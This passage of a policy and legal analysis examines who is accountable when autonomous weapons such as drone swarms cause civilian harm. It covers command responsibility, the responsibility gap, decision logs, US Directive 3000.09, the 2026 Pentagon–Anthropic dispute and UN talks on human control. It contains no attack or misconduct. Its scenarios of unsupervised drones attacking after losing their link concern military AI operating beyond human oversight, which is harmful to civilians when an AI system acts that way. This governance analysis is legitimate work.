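The second element is the main obstacle. A drone that fires at a tractor has no intent, so it commits no crime, and its commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate, but nobody can punish a drone, and the UN principles advise against describing such weapons as if they were people. The doctrine applies as usual if a human subordinate uses the weapon to commit a crime, for example by deliberately designating a clinic as a target.

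The first element, effective control, is also hard to apply to machines. A commander controls soldiers through training, orders and discipline, whereas control over a machine may depend on its design and on the means of correcting or stopping it. Some lawyers argue that a commander has effective control only if he or she constantly monitors the weapon and can abort the attack. On that view, a commander who launches a drone without a communications link would be harder to convict than one who supervises closely, even though launching without a link is riskier. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that command responsibility deepens the accountability problem instead of resolving it.

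Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, makes the best case for still relying on commanders. Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes defining meaningful human control as the control needed for responsible command. Commanders must understand what the weapon can do, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. A commander who neglected these duties could face criminal charges.

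Miller accepts that a commander who took every reasonable precaution would not be liable for an unforeseeable error. But he argues that an error can be unforeseeable only the first time. He compares such an error to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of a fault. The first accident is probably not a violation, but a commander who keeps using the bombs without investigating may commit one.

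Miller's duties are a sensible standard for commanders, but they do not remove the legal obstacle, because failing to limit a weapon is different from failing to prevent a subordinate's crime. The argument about repeated errors also works better for bombs than for software that recognizes targets. A drone might mistake a tractor for a tank one week and a bus for a missile launcher the next. After the first error, everyone knows the software makes mistakes, but they may still be unable to predict the second.

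### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of the law. Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the argument:

1. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for errors and defects in their products.
2. An autonomous machine can act in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee.
3. The manufacturer therefore lacks the control that would make it fair to blame them for those actions.
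4. Society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. As *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarizes it, the argument runs:

1. Fighting a war ethically requires that someone can justly be held accountable for the killing.
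2. If an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, no human can justly be held accountable for its choice.
3. The weapon is not a moral agent, so it cannot be accountable either.
4. Using the weapon is therefore wrong.

Matthias leaves society a choice, but Sparrow's first premise rules out one of the options. That premise is open to challenge, because armies already use bombs that sometimes go astray through nobody's fault, and few people conclude that every guided bomb is immoral. A defender of Sparrow can reply that such bombs miss because they malfunction, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill the wrong person while working as its designers intended.

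The second premise is doubtful as a general claim. Someone who releases a drone to hunt vehicles near a town can foresee that it may hit a civilian, even without knowing which one. The premise is more plausible when users tested the drone thoroughly and restricted it carefully, and it then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment. They would place accountability with the military unit as a whole, through its shared controls and established doctrine.

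People decided to build the weapon, approve it and launch it, so the machine did not act without human decisions behind it. But that does not show that any of those people is culpable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes the accountability gap as a case in which harm clearly occurs but no single link in the chain can rightly bear the blame. For example, an engineer may have followed accepted methods, a tester may have reported the results honestly, and a commander may have reasonably relied on them, in which case none of them did anything blameworthy.

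Holding the whole unit accountable helps with some of this. A military can pay compensation, withdraw the weapon or retrain the unit without proving that any individual was at fault. But a court cannot convict a unit of a war crime as it can a person, and members might hide their own carelessness behind the group.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes four gaps that the general term can conceal: nobody may be to blame, nobody may be able to explain the decision to those it affected, public institutions may give citizens no explanation, and nobody may have the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. A clear chain of command could close the last gap even if there were still nobody to blame.

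### Blame for a supervisor who could not intervene

Institutions may also close a gap in accountability by blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the operator blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". The operator nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure that many other people helped to cause, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A supervisor with a veto is especially exposed to blame for the machine's errors. In the illustrative raid of twelve drones in one minute, the machine fires at least five shots that the supervisor has no time to judge. If one of them hits a friendly aircraft, the record will still show that the supervisor had a veto and did not use it. Before blaming the supervisor, investigators should establish whether the screen displayed the error, how many other decisions were pending and whether the veto control worked.

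People who approve a machine's recommendations can be in a similar position. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, describes a commander who receives an AI recommendation to strike. A coalition partner supplied the model, and the partner's intelligence staff spent 16 hours gathering and analysing the intelligence behind the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for legal advice, and must answer under Australian law for a recommendation they cannot fully check. In the story the strike goes well. If it had gone badly, the approval would have made the commander look more responsible than they could have been.

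The opposite danger is that people escape blame they deserve. Drinkall describes "agency laundering", in which someone distances themselves from a morally suspect action by blaming the algorithm. A commander who sets careless limits and then says the drone chose the target would be doing this. The accountability of both the supervisor and the commander depends on what each was able to decide.

### Why accountability is difficult in practice

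Bo and colleagues give four reasons why it is difficult to trace an unlawful attack to the people or state responsible:

- States disagree about how the law applies to autonomous weapons, including how much human involvement it requires.
- The weapons can be unpredictable, which revives old disputes about whether unintended harm breaches the law and whether recklessness is a crime.
- Many people develop and use the weapons, and it is often unclear which of them had which duty.
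- Opaque software can make an incident hard to investigate, although digital logs may sometimes make it easier.

The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) summarises these reasons but replaces the fourth with the difficulty of foreseeing what a system will do, which the original study treats as part of the second. The distinction matters because testing can help a commander foresee an error, while a log can help investigators explain it afterwards.

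### How a swarm's decision rule affects accountability

*Whose Decision Was It?*, by Burak Oktenli, is mainly about drone swarms. A swarm needs a rule for turning the readings of many drones into one action, and its designers choose that rule long before the attack. Oktenli describes three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can be held to account | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone attacks only when it meets its own threshold | Relatively clear if a human confirmed each attack and someone recorded it | A drone may meet its threshold without any human confirmation |
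| The operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets | Unclear, because responsibility spreads across the whole operation | No single drone's record shows whether the operation was lawful |
| One drone leads and the others follow | Clearer, because investigators can look at who set the leader's parameters | If the enemy deceives the leader, every follower repeats the error |

Oktenli thinks accountability is easiest under the first arrangement because explicit human confirmations are on record. But that advantage comes from having people confirm the attacks, not from the thresholds. If the drones check only their own sensor readings, the record may show agreement among five machines but no human decision.

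The choice of rule also determines how much risk civilians face. Suppose that five drones examine each vehicle. Each drone has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank and a 90 percent chance of recognizing a real tank. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for firing | Chance of firing at a tractor | Chance of firing at a real tank |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
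| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides alone | 10% | 90% |

In this example, an attack on a tractor is more than ten times as likely when the leader decides as when the majority does. In practice the difference would probably be much smaller, because drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Still, the engineer who picks the rule is choosing how to balance missed tanks against dead farmers. If no officer reviews that choice, nobody with authority over the attack has accepted the risk.

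Giving the decision to one member of a group can make responsibility clearer, but the other members lose their say. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a formal result by Braham and van Hees about groups that decide by combining judgments on several criteria. Such a group can avoid both a responsibility gap and fragmented responsibility only if a single member determines the outcome. The result concerns people, so it applies to swarms only by analogy. In a swarm that follows a leader, the single decider is a drone, so investigators must still find the person who decided what that drone would do.

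Oktenli therefore wants lawyers to examine the rule when they review the weapon. Before the swarm flies, they should be able to say where a human makes a judgment in each mode, because a commander cannot later cite a decision that the design never required.

### A formation that scatters

These problems combine in the example of the brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation. Suppose the commander approved an attack on ten tanks in a valley, based on a sighting 20 minutes old. The order named the formation but set no boundary and gave no instructions for what to do if the tanks split up. When they scatter, the drones pursue them one by one. Two minutes later, a drone follows one tank into a village, loses it behind a barn and destroys a tractor, killing the farmer.

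A supervisor was watching all ten drones and had a veto. The software's designer had programmed the drones to keep hunting after a formation broke up. The official who approved the weapon had relied on tests in open country, where its error rate was low, and nobody had tested it near buildings.

| Person | What they authorized | What they could foresee | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
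| Supervisor | No attack, but allowed the swarm to continue | That drones leaving the valley would meet other vehicles | The whole swarm, after it split up; the last shot only with enough warning |
| Mission commander | An attack on the formation | That tanks under attack would scatter, perhaps toward the village | The pursuit, by setting a boundary or requiring a report |
| Designer | The rule that the drones keep hunting | That formations break up and that buildings make recognition harder | The pursuit, by making the drones ask or turn back |
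| Approving official | Use of the weapon by the force | That commanders might use it near buildings | Its use there, by requiring tests or restricting it |

It would be unfair to blame the supervisor for the last shot if ten drones were choosing targets within the same few seconds. But the supervisor had two minutes to notice that the formation no longer existed and suspend the whole attack. It is fair to criticize the supervisor for not doing so if the display made the change obvious and the supervisor had the authority to stop the attack.

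Suppose instead that the supervisor recognized the tractor and let the drone fire. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, ask whether failing to suspend an attack that is expected to harm civilians would count as deliberately attacking them. The law on this is unsettled. If it were a crime, command responsibility could also apply to the commander, because a human subordinate would have committed it.

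On these facts, the commander bears the most blame. Tanks often scatter when threatened, so an order that covers only a tight formation is incomplete. The approval was also ambiguous. If it covered those ten tanks wherever they went, the drones were pursuing targets the commander had chosen, and they misidentified the tractor. If it covered only the group in the valley, the drones were choosing new targets that no human had approved.

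Miller gives a similar example, in which an autonomous weapon hunts tanks and misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander in his example restricts it to stretches of road far from towns, sends it out when there is little civilian traffic and sets up roadblocks. If the situation requires a human supervisor, the commander also sets the weapon to stop attacking when it loses its link. Our commander took none of these precautions, although a boundary around the valley would have prevented the farmer's death.

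That does not make the commander a war criminal, because the commander intended to attack tanks and did not know that the drone would attack a farmer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that criminal law focuses on intent tied to a specific attack, so he also doubts that it could deal with the Zaporizhzhia strike. A court that accepted recklessness might convict the commander if the weapon's manual had included a warning about villages. Otherwise, the commander seems more likely to face disciplinary action.

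The designer made a poor choice, but criminal law would rarely apply to it. Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a war crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Designers also often finish their work before the conflict begins, which makes it hard to connect to a war crime. The designer would have a better defense if the company had clearly told the military that the drones would keep hunting.

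The official's accountability depends on what was in the certificate and the manual. Bo and colleagues note that users may assume that those before them acted in good faith, for instance by testing the weapon properly. If the official passed on the good test results without mentioning that nobody had tested the drones near buildings, much of the blame moves from the commander to the official. If the manual prohibited use near buildings and the commander chose to ignore it, that choice could be evidence of knowledge or intent.

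On the original facts, the state may owe reparation, and the commander and perhaps the official deserve discipline, but a criminal conviction is unlikely. This is a gap in criminal punishment more than in responsibility, because several people could have prevented the death and at least one of them should have.

Different facts would change the result. If jamming cut the link before the tanks scattered, the supervisor could do nothing, and the commander would have to answer for what the drones did once the link was lost. If another unit had reported the same problem a week earlier, the official would have to explain why nobody warned the commander. But suppose the tests had covered villages, the commander had set a boundary, scouts had found the area empty, and the drone still hit a tractor inside the boundary because of an error that no test had revealed. Nobody would be culpable, even though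 Hepworth and colleagues could name everyone in the chain.

### Proposals for tracing decisions

Investigators can assign responsibility in this way only if they know what each person decided. Boulanin and Bo recommend that states draw up a *scheme of responsibility*, which sets out who must do what and when, and where each person's duties begin and end. For the swarm, the scheme might require the official to state which surroundings the tests covered, and the commander to say what should happen if the formation broke up.

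Deveraux (2026) bases a framework for using lethal autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and emphasizes people's role in setting a mission's limits. A record of those limits should name the person who set each one, because the commander may have chosen the area while an engineer chose the confidence threshold. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* adds that responsibility must attach to a judgment the commander actually makes. A commander who merely signed an order full of default settings would be exercising little judgment.

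The Cove suggests procedures for naming the people who approve AI recommendations and recording what they knew:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.
- Someone flags a recommendation if its training data are suspect or the model has changed recently.
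- A review after the strike records the model, its confidence and the checks people made.

These steps would protect the commander in the 90-second scenario from some unfair blame, but they would use some of the 90 seconds. The article suggests a shorter version for urgent targets.

Logs would record what the machine did. According to Oktenli, a good log shows when the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its identification, what the identification was based on and whether it kept changing. Any alteration to the log should leave evidence. INSS also calls for decision logs that others can audit. In the village, such a log could show that the drone lost the tank behind the barn and then assigned the tractor a 93 percent chance of being the same vehicle.

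Even a perfect log can contain false information, because an enemy who spent weeks feeding the swarm misleading signals could leave records that are consistent with each other but wrong. Oktenli therefore wants militaries to check the data the system relies on as well as the log itself.

Boulanin and Bo would go further and make traceability a legal requirement, because states have a duty to search for and punish people who commit war crimes. They suggest prohibiting designs that make the cause of a harmful incident impossible to trace, possibly including machine learning that nobody can explain. This would be a severe restriction, since they also say the machine learning in current target recognition is not explainable. A less restrictive rule could require that investigators be able to reconstruct the inputs, settings and human decisions, even if they could not explain every step inside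 the software.

Someone must then use the records. Miller argues that commanders have a duty to report and investigate unexpected attacks, and that a high-level command with technical experts would probably have to run the investigation. If the investigators could not find the cause, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Some militaries already assess the results of every strike, and several conduct administrative investigations, which can find faults in a system as well as misconduct by individuals.

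Bo and colleagues report criticism that internal investigations often lack recordings, favor military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident as isolated. In the case of the tractor, an investigation confined to that afternoon could miss an earlier warning from another unit. Outside investigators might look more widely, but they usually depend on the state to share its records unless a binding UN Security Council decision backs them.

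## What current rules require

Most official texts on autonomous weapons call for human judgment, involvement or control that suits the circumstances, but do not specify whether the human should be a supervisor or a mission commander. Governments disagree about whether people can exercise all of that judgment, involvement or control before launch.

The bridge patrol is a useful test for each text. Suppose its commander writes a careful order and launches the four drones, then jamming cuts the link for the rest of the night. The drones continue to select and attack tanks within the order's limits, but nobody can watch them or call them back. A rule that requires a live supervisor forbids this, while one that allows a mission commander instead may permit it.

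### The Pentagon's 2023 directive

The main US rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons that nobody can override. When the Pentagon released the text, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

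People who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The senior commanders who run US operations must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. If officials had approved the swarm only for open country, sending it to hunt near villages would probably breach that duty.

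Some design requirements matter more once the link is gone. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only break off. The patrol's order is consistent with this, because it sets a boundary, an end time and a case in which the drones must wait for a reply. The ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story exceeded a limit when its message failed to get through. Armed drones that did the same would not comply.

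The first version of the directive, from 2012, explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits that rule, although a drone designed to select new targets in those conditions would now count as autonomous. The newer version also requires designers to minimize the consequences of failures, including failures caused by jamming or degraded communications.

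The "governable" principle, one of the AI principles that the directive incorporates, requires the department to design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". On the more plausible reading, drones that switch themselves off when something goes wrong meet this requirement, and the commander complies as long as the Pentagon has approved the drones for this kind of mission. If the principle instead required that a person always be able to switch a drone off, it would rule out the patrol, because nobody can switch off a drone that no longer receives signals. But it would then also forbid the unsupervised weapons that the directive's own definition covers.

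### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

That approval normally has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They check that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

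The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapons, and the patrol fits none of them.

| Exempt from senior review | Why the patrol does not qualify |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | The drones select tanks themselves |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks | The drones hunt along a road, and nobody can intervene after the jamming |
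| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | The drones are not defending other machines |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | The drones fire missiles |

The second and third exemptions apply only to attacks on objects, not people. They give the military a reason to keep a human on the loop, since a supervised gun that defends a ship can skip a review that an unsupervised one needs. The Pentagon therefore treats the lack of a supervisor as a reason for more scrutiny beforehand, not as a violation.

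The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The duty to allow appropriate human judgment and the law of war still apply. A waiver could still be risky for a weapon without a link, because officials are supposed to use the review to confirm that testing and design make up for the lack of supervision. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision for notifying Congress of such waivers.

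It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon began to loosen other limits on military AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department's AI strategy from the same month also redefined responsible AI. The strategy called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

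The January memo probably did not remove the requirement for appropriate human judgment, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that it "apparently removed" it. Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive in the summer, and in June the president ordered an update to the directive, which would make little sense if the memo had already replaced it. The memo did put pressure on companies that had set their own limits.

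Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to remove those terms. On February 27, Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed any lawful use.

Human Rights Watch says Anthropic's limit covers weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. If the patrol's drones used Claude to choose their targets, they would probably violate that limit. Nobody would be involved in any particular attack, even if the commander argued that writing the order was a form of involvement.

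"Any lawful use" is a weaker standard than the directive, which is a policy the Pentagon can change or waive. As Trabucco rightly notes, the law of war does not explicitly require human control. A commander who launched a drone that had never gone through senior review could therefore violate the directive without breaching the supplier's contract.

The government is also reasonably concerned about companies that keep control over their products. If a supplier could disable its software during a war, it could veto missions it knew nothing about. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can do this without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links that clause to the dispute with Anthropic. But a company can refuse a use in its contract without being able to switch off the software.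 The Pentagon could then choose another supplier before the mission, as it did in this dispute.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI in a way that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but doesn't specify whether the senior review is one of them.

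The memorandum does not assign the human a particular role, but two of its definitions are relevant to choosing one. AI must be *steerable*, meaning people can shape a system's behavior so that it pursues given objectives. A mission commander does this by writing the order. AI must also be *controllable*, meaning people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

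The patrol's commander cannot monitor the drones' operation while the link is down. Inspecting the results the next morning and correcting the software before the next patrol might count as controllability over the life of the system, but it would come too late for anyone the drones killed by mistake that night. The memorandum therefore leaves the case open, and the revised directive will have to settle whether people must be able to correct each mission or only the system as a whole.

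A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), dated June 12, warned that a rushed revision could weaken the safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, asked six questions and requested answers by June 26. They concerned:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire
- whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory
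- how the department would balance fast adoption against the danger of enemies manipulating the systems
- what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
- who was responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

The questions about allies raise an issue that is not explicit in the directive's general standard. The commander would need to agree beforehand with the neighboring country on what the patrol's drones should do if they lost the link and then strayed over the border. A supervisor could warn the neighbor or turn the drones back only while the link worked.

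On July 24, Just Security described the revision as still pending. As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, we know of no published text, so we cannot say what the revised directive requires. The Pentagon may have finished the revision without releasing it, just as it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, that doctrine says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them.

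The Pentagon is creating a command that will need such rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", but it does not address how closely people should supervise those systems. Until the Pentagon publishes a revision, the 2023 directive is the most recent public rule.

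### The Senate committee's draft

Congress may set a stricter standard. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill, which would write the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment into law. Liang reports that it would also require autonomous systems to:

- allow supervision by human operators
- include ways to intervene or end an operation
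- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

This comes close to requiring a human on the loop. A drone built without a radio would probably not comply, however well its commander planned the mission. The patrol is a harder case because its drones had a link until the enemy jammed it. If the requirements concern only design, the drones may comply. But the draft also covers how the military uses the systems, so a commander who launched them into an area where jamming was certain might violate it. Congress could remove this uncertainty by specifying what a weapon must do after it loses contact.

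The draft is stricter still about nuclear weapons, prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one under any circumstances. For conventional weapons, it mostly endorses the Pentagon's plans and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, so that commanders who could not watch their own drones could learn from what had gone wrong on other missions.

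The House Armed Services Committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. A commander without a link would not know what was allowed until the new directive came out. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its guidance

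Rules that accept a commander in place of a supervisor depend on good preparation, and recent evidence of that preparation is mixed. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, which lists 64 tasks. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that 29 of these tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The division that oversees the work had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates it did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

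The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. The projects included systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
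| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

A good team should look for risks, so the first figure is not evidence of carelessness. The other two are more worrying, although most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets are also guidance from a 2021 memo rather than binding rules. The survey covered ten of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February, too few to estimate how common these problems are. It also does not show that anyone violated Directive 3000.09.

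Uncertainty about monitoring matters most for weapons that operate without a communications link. If nobody can see the patrol's mistakes as they happen, someone has to collect data afterwards and look for patterns. The directive requires monitoring to detect changes that call for new tests. Yet the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

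The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' recommendations to address the staff shortage and define the council's duties, but had not carried them out by October 22. In a January speech, Hegseth argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that sorts surveillance images, where an analyst can correct a mistake the next day, but the argument is weaker for a drone that nobody can recall.

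### British, Australian and NATO policy

US allies also avoid a general requirement for a human in the loop. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean supervising the system in real time or controlling it by setting its operational parameters. Britain thus explicitly accepts both roles in this debate, depending on the circumstances.

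In a 2019 paper to the UN talks, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Australia described control as building up over a weapon's whole life, through legal review, design, testing, training, targeting procedures and assessment after use. Under this approach, no single stage has to provide all the control. The principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy cover every military use of AI, not only weapons. They call for clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

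| Policy | What it asks for | Does the patrol's commander comply after losing the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2022 | Human involvement that suits the context | Yes, if the limits in the order are adequate for that road |
| Australia, 2019 | Control spread over the weapon's whole life | Probably, if the earlier stages were thorough |
| NATO, 2021 | Clear responsibility and a way to deactivate a misbehaving system | Unclear, unless it is enough for the drones to deactivate themselves |

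Britain's formula is the easiest for a mission commander to satisfy because it lists setting parameters as a form of control. But the commander still has to justify relying on parameters for the place and time, since they might be adequate on an empty road at night but not on the same road at noon. Under Australia's approach, each person may assume that someone at another stage has dealt with a danger, as happened with the swarm that nobody had tested near buildings.

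### What "context-appropriate human judgement and control" means

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) use a phrase similar to Britain's, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) has been drafting possible rules in what it calls a rolling text, and the phrase is its attempt to state what people must contribute when such weapons are in use.

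According to ThePrint, the phrase is meant to ensure that weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with humanitarian law. It can hardly mean that a human must approve every target, because such weapons do not wait for approval. The dispute is about when people must exercise their judgment.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If governments decide they can, the patrol's order could be enough. Otherwise, the commander would need a link to the drones, or would have to set them to stop attacking if they lost it.

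Governments have also disagreed about the phrase's legal force. An earlier version of the text, from November 2024, would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgment and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that in 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests a distinct duty, but in a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

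Turkey's reading would let the patrol continue, provided the attacks were otherwise lawful. Campaigners accept the same general approach but want it to be more restrictive. In its September statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role. The phrase has survived partly because governments and campaigners can interpret it differently.

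The draft is less ambiguous elsewhere. GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) prohibits attacks on civilians and requires users to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. States would have to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, and would then have to destroy them. These provisions would bar a commander from using drones that could not distinguish tanks from the other vehicles on that road, but would not bar the patrol from attacking tanks when it has no link.

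### What governments agreed in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, the countries that belong to the convention agreed to spend the next two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but they did not agree that it would be a binding treaty. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, says some governments objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". All 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few reluctant states can block a stronger mandate. The United States and Russia are among those reluctant to accept binding limits.

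The experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to begin treaty negotiations immediately, as 163 states had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would ban drones programmed to hunt for people but could still allow drones that hunt tanks, within tight limits.

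The Geneva decision does not change what the patrol's commander may do now. The commander must still follow national policy and the general law of war, but no treaty specifically requires a live link to an autonomous weapon. If the experts finish on time, governments will have a text to consider in late 2028. If that text became a binding protocol, it would apply only to the states that joined it.
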